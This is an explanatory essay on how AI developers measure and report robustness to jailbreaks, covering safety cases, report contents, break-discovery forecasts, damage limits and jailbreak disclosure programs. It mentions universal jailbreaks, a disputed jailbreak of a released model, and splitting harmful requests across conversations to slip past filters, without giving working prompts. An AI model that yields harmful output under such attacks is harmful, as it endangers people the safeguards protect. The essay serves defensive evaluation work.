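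Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to make their safeguards robust to adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, to monitor models after release and to report serious incidents. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. For unknown attacks, the relevant duty is to leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the chance that somebody gets around the safeguards. The Code gives no formula for the margin, so two companies with the same test results could choose very different ones.

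OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. Under the process in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The process combines safeguards that block requests with monitoring and incident response, so the company may still detect and respond to an attack that the safeguards fail to block.

In a safety case, the developer has to write down what it assumes about unknown attacks, though this can't supply the missing evidence about them. A critic can then dispute a premise such as "nobody will find a universal jailbreak in less than 100 hours," which is much harder to do with a general assurance that the model is robust.

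### What a useful report contains

The guidance leaves developers a lot of freedom over which numbers to publish. Earlier results on broken defenses, growth curves and repairs suggest that they should report at least the following.

| What to report | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| The threat model and the rule for what counts as a break | Carlini and colleagues: without a threat model, no experiment can contradict a claim |
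| The exact system tested | The same search beat Spotlighting 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% on GPT-5 Mini |
| Effort and new breaks in each round | A total can't show whether attackers were still finding breaks at the end |
| The share of successful attacks from families seen only once | It estimates how often the next success will be of a new kind |
| Every change to the defense between rounds | A repaired defense has its own true failure rate |
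| Results on attack families withheld from the defense's builders | Gemini's results on old attacks looked much better than its results on fresh ones |
| Forecasts from at least two growth models | Four curves fitted the same four rounds but predicted from 65 to 95 breaks by round ten |
| A forecast recorded before the next round | Abdel-ghaly and colleagues: a good fit to past failures is weak evidence of good forecasts |

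Developers have to define what counts as a break before anyone attacks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute if the developer interprets the definition after seeing the result. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

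The threat model should also list the topics tested, because a robustness result can be correct for those topics and not hold for others. Davies says that companies concentrate their defenses on a narrow set of dangerous requests, so a model can look very robust in its system card and then produce offensive text on social media almost immediately.

A tested system can be hard to describe because it may include safeguards and more than one model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted users. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a different model may answer it. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in the Fable 5.1 card's attack tests ran on this fallback model. If so, a single failure rate would combine one model's strong result with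 another's weaker one. A report should give the rates separately and say how much help an attacker could get from the fallback.

OpenAI changed the GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after noticing that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises the company for reporting this plainly. To draw a discovery curve, a reader would need the failure rates before and after the change, with the old attacks rerun on the new version. OpenAI could add these rates to the change log in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

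Timm and colleagues show that much of this is practical. They report the week of testing, the number of attacks, the threshold for success and 95% intervals. They also list what they left out and say that a model that meets their standard may still be insecure. Their report covers a single round of static attacks, so it has no discovery curve to extrapolate.

### Two statements about one test

Consider an invented test of a chatbot on 100 forbidden requests. In three equal rounds, 15 people and an automated search made 24,000 attempts. They succeeded 24 times and broke 12 different requests: six in the first round, four in the second and two in the third. The developer could announce:

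> Our chatbot has a 0.1% failure rate against jailbreaks, including new and unknown ones.

The 0.1% figure is correctly calculated from 24 successes in 24,000 attempts, but most of those attempts may have had no chance of succeeding. If the testers had also submitted an old jailbreak 24,000 times, and the chatbot always blocked it, the rate would have fallen to 0.05% with no change in the defense. The leakage is 12%, or 120 times the advertised figure. The test also provides no evidence for the words "and unknown ones."

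A better statement is longer:

> Between October 5 and November 13, 2026, 15 people and an automated search attacked version 4.1 of the chatbot. They knew how its filters worked but did not have the model's weights. In 600 hours of human work and 24,000 attempts, they got harmful answers to 12 of 100 weapons requests: six in round one, four in round two and two in round three. Two people confirmed each success, and we changed nothing between rounds. Four of the 12 requests got harmful answers only through attack families that we had withheld from the defense's builders. The 24 successes fell into eight families, three of which appeared once, so we estimate that about one in eight further successes would come from a new family, though the share could be as high as a third. The failure rate on these requests is at least 12%. Two growth models predict that a similar fourth round would get harmful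 answers to one or two more requests, and we give a 90% chance that it would be no more than five. The models predict totals of 15 and 20 by round ten, and we make no estimate of the final level. The forecast does not cover attackers with new methods or stronger AI models. It expires on February 13, 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its filters or its tools, or learn of a new attack family.

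The two growth models are Goel and Okumoto's exponential curve, whose best fit predicts 1.3 new breaks in round four, and Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic curve, whose best fit predicts 1.8. The upper figure of five allows for chance and for uncertainty in the fits, since 12 broken requests are very little data. If the fourth round breaks 20 new requests, the forecast was wrong. No fourth-round result could contradict the first statement as clearly, because 20 newly broken requests might still come from only a few dozen successes in thousands of attempts.

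### What happens after a break

Even the better statement covers only attackers similar to the testers. For other attackers, a developer has to assume that one will eventually break the defense, and show that the damage would be limited.

Suppose that attackers find λ new jailbreaks a year, that each works for D days before the developer repairs it, and that attackers use it u times a day. The expected number of uses per year is

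λ × D × u.

Six jailbreaks that each take 14 days to repair and are used 50 times a day give 4,200 uses. Halving either the repair time, D, or the rate of jailbreaks, λ, cuts the number to 2,100. The developer has much better evidence about D than about λ, because it can time its own responses but can't count attacks that nobody has found yet. The average number of uses is a poor guide, though, if a single use could contribute to a catastrophe.

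Repair times cover only the breaks that the developer noticed. A drill can help show how many go unnoticed. An outside team uses a working jailbreak from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and records how long the staff take to respond. If the staff catch 18 of 20 such attacks, the 95% interval for the share they miss runs from about 1% to 32%. A new kind of attack may also be harder to notice than the ones used in the drill.

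OpenAI combines refusals and real-time filters with later detection. It has also improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, which matters when attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Closing or restricting an account makes each new attempt harder, although a determined attacker may open another one.

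In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with barriers at each stage. Suppose an attacker needs help with five steps, and safeguards stop each one 80% of the time. If the barriers fail independently, the attacker completes the chain with a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But if a universal jailbreak that gets past one barrier gets past all five, the probability is 20%. The argument depends on barriers that fail for different reasons. An identity check or a control on laboratory materials can still work after a jailbreak defeats every filter.

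After the reported Fable 5 jailbreak, the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure is useful, but it covers only a known attack, and a repair can miss related attacks, as the P2Patch experiments showed for ordinary software. A fuller report would include how the classifier performed against people who knew about it and tried to get around it, how many harmless requests it blocked, and how many days the repair took.

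### Jailbreaks that never reach the record

A developer can't fix or count a jailbreak that nobody reports to it. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, and FAR.AI's Gleave argue that outside researchers often have no safe way to report one. In August 2026, they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes. Both companies ran bounty programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be admitted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed.

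Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offered less, excluding jailbreaks from whatever programs they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, so a disclosure program is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. The mixed results from PatchBench partly support each side.

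Secrecy also distorts public discovery curves. If researchers find ten jailbreaks and nondisclosure agreements cover eight, an outside analyst sees two, and the curve can look flat because the other eight are unpublished. The agreements may also keep capable people from joining a bounty, which could be one reason it has few successes. One Hacker News user with an interest in the field wrote that signing one was "a lot to ask." If someone finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, the agreements don't clearly allow them to warn the other companies.

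Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that nondisclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want developers to publish their grading rules and accept reports all year. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, alert every affected company, and publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity, and how long each company took to fix them. Those statistics would supply much of the missing data on λ and D.

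Software security has had a similar institution, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though it depends on AI companies choosing to respond. Anthropic has also started an unpaid program through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. This suggests that at least one developer considers more open reporting manageable for one kind of risk.

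### Objections to detailed reports

**Detail could help attackers.** A report that names the weakest topic or the most successful attack family shows attackers where to start. Leaving out the prompts doesn't remove this risk, because Timm and colleagues found that the mechanism behind a jailbreak often still works after companies have blocked the published wording. But most of what makes a report useful, such as hours, attempts, new breaks per round and forecasts, reveals very little about how the attacks work. A developer can publish those items at once, delay naming attack families until it has repaired them, and give the full record to an independent evaluator. Timm and colleagues did something similar when they published counts and sent unredacted transcripts only to the affected companies.

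An executive must decide whether to release a model, and a page of qualifications won't settle that. One number can help if its unit and direction are clear, as in "at least 12% of requests after 600 hours of attack." The developer should choose the number and the threshold before the test, because different measures can favor different defenses, as PAIR and the gradient attack did with the two versions of the small Qwen3 model. Otherwise, the developer could justify either choice by picking the measure afterwards. A safety case also ends in a single decision, but it records the reasons so that others can check them.

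Developers can game any report by hiring weak attackers, padding the number of attempts, choosing a lenient judge, or stopping testing when the curve looks flat. This is harder if they fix the plan in advance, let outsiders choose some of the attackers, and publish every round, including those that went badly. None of these measures would stop a company determined to mislead, but recorded forecasts at least leave evidence. A developer who predicts no more than five new breaks and repeatedly gets 20 will lose credibility. Developers could avoid this by always predicting "between 0 and 100", so evaluators should score forecasts by the probability they gave to the actual result, which rewards narrow ranges only when they are right.
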